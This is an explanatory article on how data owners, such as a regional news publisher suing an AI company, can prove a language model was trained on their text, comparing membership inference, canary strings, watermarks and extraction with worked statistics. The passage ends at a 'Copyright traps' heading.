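# Proving that a model was trained on your data without retraining it: canaries, watermarks and text extraction compared

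## What has to be proved, to whom, and with what access to the model

A training-data proof is evidence meant to convince a third party that a company trained a particular AI model on particular data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) gave the problem this name in *Position*, after news publishers, programmers and a picture agency sued AI companies, accusing them of training on their work without permission. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) points out that developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rarely disclose exactly what text they trained on. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from how the finished model behaves.

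### A publisher, a chatbot and a court

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their products. The Times and four other news plaintiffs now claim infringement of more than 10.8 million works. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI argues that the plaintiffs' own experts tie only 6.3 million of these works to training, and that there is no evidence the other 4.5 million or so were copied.

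Most of the legal argument concerns fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judge Sidney Stein had not yet ruled on it when Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reviewed the filings on 2 November, and Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) mentions a possible trial next year. A training-data proof addresses the prior factual question of whether the work was used, and has no bearing on whether training was fair. A defendant can leave the factual question open while arguing the law. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) against a group of book authors, OpenAI does not dispute, for that motion only, that it used at least one of their books. In its memorandum of the same title and date (2026) against the news publishers,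 OpenAI refers to its "alleged use" of their articles.

The Times has had nearly three years of litigation to gather evidence. Suppose a regional news publisher with 50,000 articles online is only now starting out. Its editors notice that a chatbot answers questions about their local stories suspiciously well, and they want to sue the company behind it. The publisher is the data owner, the party claiming that someone used its data. The provider is the company that trained the chatbot's model or serves it to the public. The verifier is the person who must be convinced, here a judge; in other disputes it would be a regulator or an auditor. The data owner need not run the test itself. *Perturb Your Data* (2025), which proposes one of the watermark tests, allows an authorised intermediary to run it.

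A striking model output is not enough on its own, because the verifier also hears from the other side. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to make the Times hand over the prompts behind an exhibit of ChatGPT outputs that copied its articles. A publisher can expect the same demand, which is a reason to keep a record of every query from the first day.

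A proof also has to separate training from retrieval. Many chatbots can search the web, fetch an article and quote it, even if the provider never trained the model on it. USA Today and 13 affiliated publishers sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to PayAuthors' *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026), they allege that WebText, a dataset OpenAI built for an early model, held 83,266 entries from usatoday.com. They also exhibit answers in which, they say, GPT-5.6 retrieved and reproduced their articles. The WebText allegation, if true, is evidence about training, but the answers may be evidence of copying through retrieval instead. A tester who wants to learn about training has to switch web search off.

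Finally, "given data" can mean one article or a whole archive. Pooling 50,000 articles makes a faint signal easier to detect, but a positive result then shows only that the provider used some of the archive. This is a limitation when damages depend on how many articles were used, as they would for the news plaintiffs in New York, who want statutory damages for each article.

### How training leaves a trace

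A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In OpenAI's example, a model given "drink red wine with" might assign 35% to "chicken" and 20% to "beef". Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the source text, then adjusts the model's parameters, up to trillions of numerical values, to make that token slightly more probable.

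The size of the miss is the loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer; for a passage of n tokens it is the average:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

If the article continues with "beef" and the model gave that word a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. If further training raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51. Low loss means that the model gave the actual text a high probability.

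Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the provider runs this procedure over a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower selection, for instance to imitate a style. Providers also use later rounds of training to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, which may hinder attempts to extract an article from them.

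Models memorise a passage better when it is repeated in the training data, because each pass over it pushes the parameters towards the same sequence. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), this is the most widely corroborated finding about memorisation in language models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a controlled experiment. They trained two versions of each model, at one billion and eight billion parameters, one on an ordinary English corpus and the other on the same corpus with extra passages inserted. They inserted each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. How well a model memorised a passage depended on the passage's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. For example, a password that appeared once in 100 billion tokens was memorised better than the same password appearing once in 500 billion.

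This weakening is called dilution, and it is severe for the regional publisher. At 800 tokens each, its 50,000 articles come to 40 million tokens. Llama 3, an openly released commercial model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the archive would make up less than three parts in a million. By comparison, all the text that Wei and colleagues inserted made up 160 parts in a million of their larger corpus. A wire story copied by two hundred websites is more likely to leave a detectable trace in a model than an exclusive that ran once, but providers also try to remove such copies. OpenAI says it has removed duplicates from its training data since at least 2019 and, starting with GPT-3, has also looked for near-verbatim copies.

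The publisher has to show that the loss on its article is lower than it would have been if the provider had left the article out of the training data. A low loss alone proves little. The opening of the Gettysburg Address has a low loss because it appears in thousands of documents, and a weather report may have a low loss because weather reports are all alike.

### The proof as a hypothesis test

The standard statistical form for this kind of claim is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider did not train the model on the data in question, and the data owner tries to show that the model's behavior would be very unlikely if that were true.

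Zhang and colleagues point out that the null hypothesis, that the model was not trained on the publisher's article, is vague. Countless datasets lack the article, including unrealistically small or large ones, and a model's behaviour would depend on which of them it was trained on. They make the hypothesis precise by imagining that the provider has collected its dataset, including the article, and flips a fair coin to decide whether to keep the article or delete it before training. Nothing else in the dataset changes, and the null hypothesis is that the coin flip led the provider to delete the article.

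The data owner next picks a test statistic, a number computed from the model and the data, such as the loss on the article, and fixes in advance which values will count as an accusation. Two error rates then describe the test:

- The false positive rate is how often the test accuses a model whose provider left the data out. In symbols it is Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | null], where f is the model, x the data, T the statistic and S the set of accusing values. The probability runs over the randomness of training a model without x.
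- Power is how often the test detects training that did take place: the same expression, for models trained with x.

The p-value of a result is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of an outcome at least as extreme as the one observed. A data owner who accuses only when the p-value is 0.01 or less has a false positive rate of at most 1%, provided the p-value is calculated correctly. Much published work gives no such guarantee. *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for auditing the use of datasets, defines an audit as a procedure that returns 1 for infringement and 0 otherwise, so a judge cannot tell from the output alone how often the procedure is wrong. The survey names formal guarantees as a gap that future work should fill because courts will need them.

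A p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 99% chance that the provider trained on the data. Imagine 1,000 publishers, each testing one model. In 100 of these pairs the provider did use the publisher's articles; in 900 it did not. The test has a power of 50% and accuses at 0.01. It flags 50 of the 100 real cases and, on average, 9 of the 900 innocent ones. Of 59 accusations, 50 are correct, or about 85%. If dilution cuts the power to 10%, the test finds only 10 real cases against the same 9 false alarms, and an accusation is barely better than a coin toss. The general rule, with π for the share of pairs in which training took place, is:

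chance that an accusation is correct = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The test supplies the power and the false positive rate. The starting share π has to come from other evidence, perhaps server logs that show the provider's crawler downloading the archive. π matters less when the p-value is much smaller. With a threshold of one in a million and power still at 50%, the 900 innocent pairs would produce 0.0009 false accusations on average, and a sceptical judge and a credulous one would reach nearly the same conclusion.

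This arithmetic assumes a single test. A publisher who runs 100 independent tests on a model that was not trained on its data has a 63% chance of getting at least one p-value at or below 0.01. If it shows the court only that result, the stated error rate is far too low, so the verifier needs to know how many tests the publisher ran.

### Why nobody can rerun the training

One way to check is to train the same model again without the articles and compare the two versions. Researchers do this routinely with small models, as with the matched versions in *Hubble*. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why it doesn't work against a commercial provider. An outsider doesn't know the full training set or the training procedure, and retraining would be too expensive even if they did. OpenAI says a useful model needs hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words of text.

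A single retraining run would not be enough, because training involves chance and two models trained on identical data will differ somewhat in their loss on any given article. To get a p-value of 0.01 this way, the tester would need at least 99 retrained models, and the suspect model's loss would have to be more extreme than all of theirs. Only the provider, which is also the defendant, has the means to attempt even one such run.

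Any workable proof therefore has to get its error rate from somewhere other than retraining.

### What the tester can see

How much a test can find depends on what the tester can get out of the model. There are three levels:

| Access | What the tester has | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | The model's parameters ("weights"), from which the tester can compute anything, including the loss on any text | The provider has released the model for download |
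| Score | Token probabilities or next-token predictions on a text of the tester's choosing | A programming interface that returns them, or a court order |
| Text-only | Generated text in reply to prompts | A consumer chatbot |

Du and colleagues, like most of the field, use a coarser division between white-box access, where the auditor knows the model's structure and parameters, and black-box access, where the auditor can choose inputs and see the outputs. Most of the methods in their survey need only black-box access, but many of these use output probabilities, which a publisher can't get as a customer of a chatbot that returns only text.

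The Times litigation shows how much access to a model can change within a single dispute. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recounts the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI released GPT-1 and GPT-2 openly but kept GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closed. An ordinary ChatGPT user sees only the text those later models produce, and that text may have passed through a filter OpenAI built to screen outputs for passages from its training data. According to OpenAI, some of the plaintiffs' experts worked with non-public GPT models and with settings available only through its programming interface. The regional publisher has none of this access until a judge orders it, and it may need some evidence to get that order.

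The usual academic tool for the job is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training set. Zhang and colleagues argue that on ordinary text it cannot supply a trustworthy false positive rate, and they name three kinds of test that can:

- **Canaries.** The data owner plants a random string in its data before publication and later checks whether the model finds that string more predictable than equally random strings it could have planted instead.
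- **Watermarks.** The data owner runs a statistical pattern, set by a secret key, through the whole of a text or image and later looks for traces of that pattern in the suspect model.
- **Extraction.** The tester gets the model to output a verbatim or near-verbatim passage of the data, long and distinctive enough that coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

Canaries and watermarks have to be in the data before the provider collects it. The regional publisher has already put 50,000 unmarked articles online, and a crawler may have copied them years ago, so extraction is the only one of the three methods it can use for those articles.

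## Why membership inference cannot supply the proof

The obvious membership inference test is to measure the model's loss on one of the regional publisher's articles and accuse the provider if the loss is low enough. Researchers call such tests attacks, and most published attacks refine this idea. Zhang and colleagues argue that their objection about the false positive rate also applies to future attacks, however good they become.

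### One model, many texts

Because the false positive rate is a probability over models trained without the article, measuring it would take the retraining that the publisher cannot do. Published methods therefore swap the roles. They hold the suspect model fixed and run the test on many other texts that the provider cannot have used. Researchers call these texts non-members, and call the texts in the training set members. With T, f and S as before, the estimate becomes:

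estimated false positive rate = share of non-members x′ for which T(f, x′) ∈ S

Zhang and colleagues use an invented example to show how far the false positive rate measured on other non-members can be from the true rate. Suppose that when a provider leaves the publisher's article out of training, the loss on that article is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, by chance. The loss on every other unseen text is always 1. The publisher accuses the provider whenever the loss on its article is below 0.5. This rule would flag half of all models not trained on the article, so the true false positive rate is 1/2. But a publisher that tests a thousand other non-members sees a loss of 1 every time and reports a rate of 0. Testing more non-members would not help, because the error comes from how the loss on this one article varies across models, and the publisher has only one model.

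Canaries avoid this problem because the probability of a false positive can be calculated over the data owner's random choice of canary instead of over training runs, provided that the choice doesn't affect anything else in the training data. Ordinary articles are not chosen at random, so researchers have looked for comparison texts similar enough to play the role of the canaries that were not drawn.

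### Later articles

The easiest non-members to find are articles written after the provider collected its data. If it stopped collecting in 2024, nothing from 2026 can be in the training set. But a test that compares articles from 2021 with articles from 2026 may detect only the difference in date. Even if the provider skipped the publisher's 2021 report on a vaccination centre, it trained the model on plenty of other text about vaccination centres. The model's loss on that report will therefore probably be lower than its loss on a story about something that happened after training.

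Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, checked how much of the published success of these attacks could come from such differences. They took eight membership inference benchmarks and built simple classifiers that use only the text and never query a model. Some count words, and others look for dates. The blind classifiers beat the best reported attack on all eight benchmarks. The table gives the five that the paper scored by true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.

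| Benchmark | Members / non-members | False positive rate | Power of best attack | Power of blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 / from 2023 on | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | Old books added to Project Gutenberg before / after February 2019 | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all months | Research papers from before March 2023 / from March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
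| LAION-MI | English image captions / captions translated into English | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Research papers from February 2023 / from March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some of the clues were trivial. The Gutenberg benchmark used books matched by original publication date, but Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the front of its files, so links that once ended in .htm now ended in .html. With the formatting removed, the classifier still detected 16.6% of members. For the research papers, guessing "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later was enough.

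These results show that the benchmarks cannot distinguish an attack that detects training from one that detects dates, though they do not prove that the attacks extract nothing from the model. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly with Min-K% Prob, an attack that scores a text by its least probable words. The researchers replaced the supposed members in WikiMIA with Wikipedia text that the developers of the Pythia models had held out of training. Both groups were now non-members, so a sound attack should have found no difference, but Min-K% Prob still reached an AUC of 0.7. (AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing.) When they compared real members with non-members from the same Wikipedia collection, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

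### Articles from either side of the cutoff

The publisher could shrink the gap by testing articles from the month before the provider's cutoff date, when the provider says it stopped collecting training data, and using articles from the month after as non-members. The adjacent-months benchmark in the table follows this design, and the blind classifier's power there is 2.7% at a false positive rate of 1%, which is close to guessing. This design largely removes the difference in date, but some differences between months remain. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from the adjacent month to contain "GPT-4" or the tag of one conference's final submissions.

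The drawback is that the test now covers only one month of the archive, and Zhang and colleagues add that it may well be the wrong month to test. With a cutoff in April 2023, the newest item in the training set dates from that month, but the provider may have last crawled the publisher's site in 2022. Every article under test would then be a non-member, even though the provider had used thousands of older ones. Recent articles have also had less time to spread across the web, so the training data holds fewer copies of them and the model memorises them less well. The cutoff is also uncertain, because OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include some material from after the official date.

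### Unpublished drafts and dataset inference

Maini and colleagues propose a different comparison group: text that the data owner wrote but never published, such as earlier drafts. They also stop trying to judge single passages. Their method, dataset inference, pools weak evidence from many texts:

1. The data owner gives a trusted third party a set of suspect texts and a set of private texts of the same kind. The third party splits each set in two.
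2. On the first halves, it computes 52 membership scores for every text and fits a linear formula that weights them so as to tell suspect texts from private ones.
3. On the second halves, it applies the formula and runs a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages. The null hypothesis is that the suspect texts look no more like training data than the private ones.

"LLM Dataset Inference: Did you train on my dataset?" tested dataset inference, which pools membership inference scores across many texts, on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile has 20 parts, each with training text and held-out text. With 1,000 texts from each side, the test detected the training text in all 20 parts at a p-value below 0.1, often 10⁻³⁰ or less. It raised no false alarms when both sides were held-out text. This is good evidence that pooling gives the test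 power, but weaker evidence about its error rate, because a test with a 10% false positive rate would still raise no false alarms in 20 independent comparisons about 12% of the time.

The method requires access to the model's scores and two sets of text that differ only in whether they were published. Drafts may not meet the second requirement, because an editor has usually tightened and completed the final version. These edits may make it more predictable to a model, whether or not the provider trained on it.

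Zhang and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone" was as likely a title as the real one. The unpublished Leo Osborne version is then a perfect draft, identical except for the name. If a provider removes every excerpt of the books from its training data, its model will still have a lower loss on the Harry Potter version, because it has trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter and on none about Leo Osborne. The test would give a false positive for a provider that never used the books. To get the true error rate, one would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne everywhere on the web, undo the books' influence on popular culture, and retrain.

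Zhang and colleagues argue from the example and do not measure the effect, so its size for a local news story is an open question. It should be small for a council report that nobody quoted and large for an exclusive that other outlets picked up. Either way, the publisher would have to convince the judge that no summary, quotation or follow-up of its articles reached the training data.

Dataset inference can also fail without any such influence. In a follow-up paper, *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them, and trained a Pythia model further on 450 of them. They then compared two groups of the remaining posts. The model had trained on neither group, but dataset inference still reported training, with p-values of 0.002 or lower. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in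 topic between posts, which grew as they took more passages from each post. A likely reason is that the t-test treats 25 passages from one post as 25 independent pieces of evidence, which they are not.

They generate the comparison text instead. They train a generator on the data owner's writing, give it the first half of a passage, and compare its ending with the real one. Because machine-written endings differ from human ones anyway, they train two classifiers to distinguish the real endings from the generated ones. The first uses only the text, and the second also uses the suspect model's scores. If the second does clearly better, the scores must carry information about training. On the blog, the test gave the right answer for both the posts used in training (p = 0.01) and the others (p = 0.13). It was also right on 16 parts of the Pile at a threshold of 0.05. But at the threshold of 0.1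 that Maini and colleagues had used, it would have produced false accusations for four of the 16 sets not used in training. Synthetic endings do not solve the Harry Potter problem either, because nobody has ever quoted them, as people have the real text.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both versions and a third method on 25 models, and 201 of 335 results were correct. The original version wrongly identified three sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, as trained on the practice questions of two well-known tests, MMLU and DROP. This is the kind of error that matters most to a defendant. The comparison texts were the official exam questions of the same tests, and even these may differ from the practice questions in difficulty or style.

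With 2,000 documents per set, the synthetic version got 12 of 32 results right, and four of its 20 errors were false accusations. With a generator trained on almost the whole collection, it got 23 right, and all nine errors were missed detections. The regional publisher's 50,000 articles might be enough for this, but a novelist's output probably would not be. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such tests can supplement disclosure of the training data but cannot yet replace it.

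### Near neighbours of a training text

Even an attack with a low measured error rate can fail on the texts a defendant would choose. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine a trial in which an auditor gives the judge a list of items the attack has flagged and a low false positive rate measured on a broad sample. The defendant, who doesn't need to know how the attack works, presents non-members that closely resemble the flagged items and asks the judge to run the attack on those.

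Rezaei and Liu did this with small image classifiers, finding the lookalikes in a public collection, generating them, or slightly altering other images. In one case the false positive rate rose from 0.003% on the auditor's sample to about 5% on similar images from the public collection, a factor of more than 1,800. For a different attack and dataset, the increase was only threefold. They conclude that the attacks detect that a model has memorised a *kind* of image but do not show which image of that kind was in the training set. They compare this with firearm examination, where the measured error rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% once studies no longer guaranteed that the right gun was among the candidates.

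These figures do not apply to language models, but the same defence does. A near neighbour of a news article would be a rival's report on the same council meeting, with the same names and quotations. A provider that licensed the rival's archive could run the publisher's test on articles it can prove it never used, and show the judge how many the test wrongly flags as training data.

### Stronger attacks and recent replies

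Most of the attacks so far avoid training any new models, which could explain their weakness. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to one billion parameters, on random halves of a pool of web text, so each text was in the training data of about half the models. For any text, they could then check whether the suspect model's loss fitted better with the losses of models trained on it or those of models that were not. This samples the null hypothesis directly, as the definition requires.

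The attack did only slightly better than guessing. With 128 reference models and ordinary training, which makes one pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on model size. It reached 0.797 for a model trained for ten passes. In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently marked as members were non-members. For many individual texts, the verdict was close to arbitrary and could change with the random order of the training data. So even a tester who can sample from the null hypothesis gets weak evidence about a single text that the provider used once.

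*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, a 2026 study of OLMo 2, reaches a similar view. It separates membership of one document from membership of a whole dataset, and finds that the amount of evidence they require differs by more than a factor of ten. Attacks did best on short forum posts when matching non-members were available, and much worse on long documents. Most documents gave some signal, but the error rate at any useful threshold was "unacceptable for an individual accusation".

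Other recent work tries to justify the error rate more rigorously. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) defends attacks that use reference models, arguing that they test the right null hypothesis if the reference models are exchangeable with the suspect model. This means that, under the null hypothesis, the suspect model could just as well have been any of them. Even differences in hardware can break this condition, and an outsider who has to guess the provider's data and training recipe is unlikely to meet it.

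*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) guarantees a cap on the share of non-members that the attack flags, but the guarantee depends on a calibration set of known non-members, so the publisher still has to find texts that match its own. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same requirement, although it removes the need for access to the model's scores by training the model a little further and observing how its output shifts.

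The most ambitious reply is *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026). It defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a text in training, and proposes ways to correct for differences between members and non-members without retraining. This could make published scores for attacks far more trustworthy, but whether it helps in court is less clear. Such corrections generally require members and non-members to overlap in the features that distinguish them, and articles from 2021 and 2026 do not overlap in date. An attack's corrected average performance also does not give the false positive rate for one publisher's article, as the invented example with rates of 1/2 and 0 shows.

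### Where membership inference is sound

The objection does not apply when the tester controls the training. A provider that wants to know whether its model leaks medical records can train versions with and without particular records and measure the false positive rate directly. Providers and researchers can use the same approach to audit differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. If they can tell the two versions apart more often than the guarantee allows, the software has a fault.

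Zhang and colleagues also accept membership inference as a filter. In some extraction attacks, researchers generate a huge number of outputs, use membership scores to pick out the promising ones, and then check those against real documents. A false positive at this stage wastes a little time but doesn't lead to an accusation. Rezaei and Liu likewise see a role for the attacks during investigation, before anyone makes a claim in court. A publisher with score access could use the attacks to choose which articles to try to extract, though they may not help much. Hayes and colleagues found that their attack's 1,000 most confident picks included 713 real members, but they could extract none of those 713 with meaningful probability.

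## Planting random strings and ranking them against alternatives

The regional publisher cannot change the copies of its articles that crawlers have already taken, but it can add a canary, such as a meaningless reference number, to its pages from now on. Testing a model for the canary requires open-weight or score access, because the test compares losses.

The idea comes from research on privacy. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model trained on private messages would memorise the secrets in them. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the combined text. Then they computed the probability the model gave the sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The inserted number ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up,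 281265117, which differs by one digit.

### The procedure

Zhang and colleagues turned this ranking into a test whose false positive rate a third party can check. For the publisher it would run as follows:

1. Define a set X of possible strings, for example all nine-digit numbers, and let a computer draw one of them, each with the same probability.
2. Keep the draw secret, and lodge a commitment so that others can check later that the string has not changed.
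3. Publish the string in the documents, for instance as a reference number hidden in the code of every page.
4. Once there is a model to test, compute its loss on the string, preceded by the same words as on the page. Do the same for alternatives from X.
5. Report the string's rank, counting from the lowest loss.

Anyone who opens the page's code can read the number, so keeping the draw secret means telling nobody that it is a canary. Otherwise, someone might have a reason to repeat it elsewhere or delete it. Crawlers do pick up hidden text. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) put a string in an invisible part of a web page, and Apache Nutch, the crawling software used by the public web archive Common Crawl, retrieved it. A provider's filtering or deduplication may still remove the string.

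Suppose the publisher draws 456-844-200. A model that has never seen this number should give each digit a probability of roughly 10%, which is a loss of about 2.3 per digit. The publisher samples 9,999 other nine-digit numbers, and their losses range from 1.9 to 2.7. The loss on its own number is 1.4, the lowest of all 10,000.

If the provider had not trained on the publisher's pages, nothing would distinguish the published number from the other 9,999. Each of the 10,000 would have had the same chance of being the one the publisher drew, so the chance that the published number comes first is 1 in 10,000. That is the p-value. In general:

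p = (1 + number of alternatives with a loss as low or lower) / (1 + number of alternatives)

If 37 alternatives had done at least as well, the p-value would be 38/10,000, or 0.0038. The numerator is 38 because it includes the canary itself. Otherwise, a canary that ranked first would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

More alternatives allow a smaller p-value, down to one in a billion if the publisher tests every nine-digit number. As a shortcut, Carlini and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped curve to the losses of a sample of alternatives and used it to estimate how extreme the canary's loss was. The curve fitted their data very well. In court, though, the defendant could dispute the assumption that the losses follow this curve, and the publisher can avoid relying on it by testing more alternatives, which takes little compute.

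They reported their results as exposure, a measure that later studies have kept:

exposure = log₂ |X| − log₂ rank

When the tester ranks the canary against all of X, exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the p-value. An exposure of 1 means p = 0.5, an exposure of 10 means p is roughly 1 in 1,000, and each additional point halves the p-value.

### Why the false positive rate is at most k/|X|

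Suppose the publisher accuses the provider whenever the canary ranks k-th or better among the strings in X. A string's rank is the number of strings in X, including itself, whose loss is equal or lower, so ties count against the publisher.

Take any particular model f that the provider might have trained without the publisher's pages. At most k strings in X can rank k-th or better in it. The publisher's draw had no influence on f, so the canary is equally likely to be any string in X:

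Pr[rank ≤ k | f] ≤ k/|X|

The same limit holds for every model the training run could have produced, so it also holds for the average over those models. The false positive rate is therefore at most k/|X|.

The proof needs no retraining and no knowledge of the provider's data. It also holds when a model predicts some strings more easily than others. Almost any model will predict 123456789 easily, but the publisher was no more likely to draw that number than any other. If the publisher drew a different number, 123456789 is just one of the alternatives that may rank above the canary.

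The bound depends on two conditions, one of which is that the publisher drew the string uniformly from X. This condition fails if an editor picks a number that looks right, or if the publisher draws several canaries and reports only the best result. It also fails if a reference number contains the publication date, because a model may predict dates more easily than other digits.

The other condition is that the string influences nothing else in the training data. The Harry Potter books fail this condition because people write about them, whereas a hidden random number gives people nothing to discuss. But if a blogger finds the number and writes a post about "the secret code 456-844-200", a provider could fail the test by training on that post without using the publisher's site.

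Old pages can also carry canaries. The publisher could add its number to all 50,000 articles tomorrow, but a positive result would apply only to copies crawled after the change.

### How long a string, in how many documents

The bound limits false accusations but does not guarantee detection, which depends on how well the model memorises the string. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, varied the string's design to see what improves detection. They trained models with 70 million parameters on 100 million tokens of mixed text, appended a random string to some of the documents, and compared each model's loss on that string with its losses on other random strings.

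One study measured strength as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the canary's loss and the average loss of the alternatives. It treated −2 as equivalent to a p-value of about 0.05. Converting a very large Z-score into a tiny p-value requires the alternatives' losses to follow a normal curve, so the plain rank is safer for a proof.

Planting the canary in more documents made it easier to detect, but the gain was small beyond about 200 documents. By then the model had nearly learned the string, so its loss was already close to zero and could not fall much further.

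Longer strings were also easier to detect, because the loss is averaged over the string's tokens, and an average over 80 random characters varies less from string to string than an average over 10. The alternatives' losses therefore cluster more tightly, and the canary stands out more clearly. A nine-digit number is convenient as an example, but an 80-character string is a better choice for a publisher that has room for one.

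Using one string everywhere gives the model many chances to learn it, but a positive result cannot identify individual articles. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate number for each article, which could in principle do so, but the model may see each number only once. The publisher could still pool the ranks, because the draws are independent, although the pooled result would not identify individual articles either. If the provider used none of the articles, the average rank of 50,000 canaries should be very close to the middle, at 50%. An average of 49.5% would already have a p-value of about 0.00005.

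### Lookalike characters

A hidden string placed beside the article is lost when someone copies only the visible text. Wei, Wang and Jia also tested a mark inside the words, made by replacing letters with Unicode lookalikes. Unicode assigns a code to every character, and some letters, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", look the same on screen but have different codes. The researchers chose 28 such substitutions. Readers can't see the swaps, but they change the tokens a model receives. For example, "dream" is normally one token but becomes four when one letter is replaced.

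In the simpler version of this mark, each of the 28 characters is replaced or kept throughout the collection according to one random draw. The other version uses a separate draw for every distinct word. It was easier to detect and about as strong as a random string of 20 characters.

The weakness appears when several data owners use the method. Most words have only a few possible spellings, so with enough owners the training data contains nearly all of them, including the alternatives each canary is ranked against. The canary then no longer stands out. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with 50 marks in one training set, where none of the lookalike marks came close to statistical significance. Random strings largely avoid the problem, because there are so many possible strings that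 memorising a few dozen hardly affects the rest.

### From small models to large ones

Wei, Wang and Jia next kept the number of marked documents at 256 while increasing the rest of the training data to as much as 12 billion tokens. Loss on the canary rose with the amount of data in the 70-million-parameter model, so dilution weakened the test there, but it barely changed in a 410-million-parameter model.

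To test a large model, the researchers used strings that nobody had planted for the purpose. Programmers often post hashes, which are long, random-looking codes computed from a file by a formula. The researchers collected frequent hashes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tested them on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM's training collection of 341 billion tokens is largely public, so they could count how often each hash occurred in it.

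Detection was reliable from about 90 occurrences, at a threshold of Z = −2. Length also mattered. One 128-character hash had a Z-score of −10 after 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 to give a strong result. Two long hashes gave weak results despite many occurrences, because most of the repeats were in a single document. A publisher should therefore put its string once on each of many pages rather than repeat it on one.

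These results date from 2024, and BLOOM is from 2022. Newer evidence comes from the *Hubble* models, for which Wei and colleagues inserted passages into the training data a random number of times. The table shows how well loss alone separated inserted passages from similar ones left out, using an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

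| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Templated biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exam questions | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These passages are ordinary text rather than random strings, but the pattern fits the BLOOM result. One copy is close to useless for detection, and detection becomes nearly certain somewhere between 16 and 64 copies. The larger *Hubble* models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones.

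Memorization also depended on when the passages appeared in training, which a publisher can't control. The finished one-billion-parameter model had forgotten passages inserted only during the first quarter of training. It memorized passages inserted only in the last quarter better than passages that were spread out.

In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3's, a string would need about 1,900 copies to be as frequent as one with 64 copies in *Hubble*, and about 4,000 to be as frequent as one with 90 in BLOOM. These are rough extrapolations, and a larger model might need fewer. The publisher's 50,000 pages would be enough by either estimate if the provider collected most of them and kept the hidden text, but a novelist's single web page would not.

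### Copyright traps

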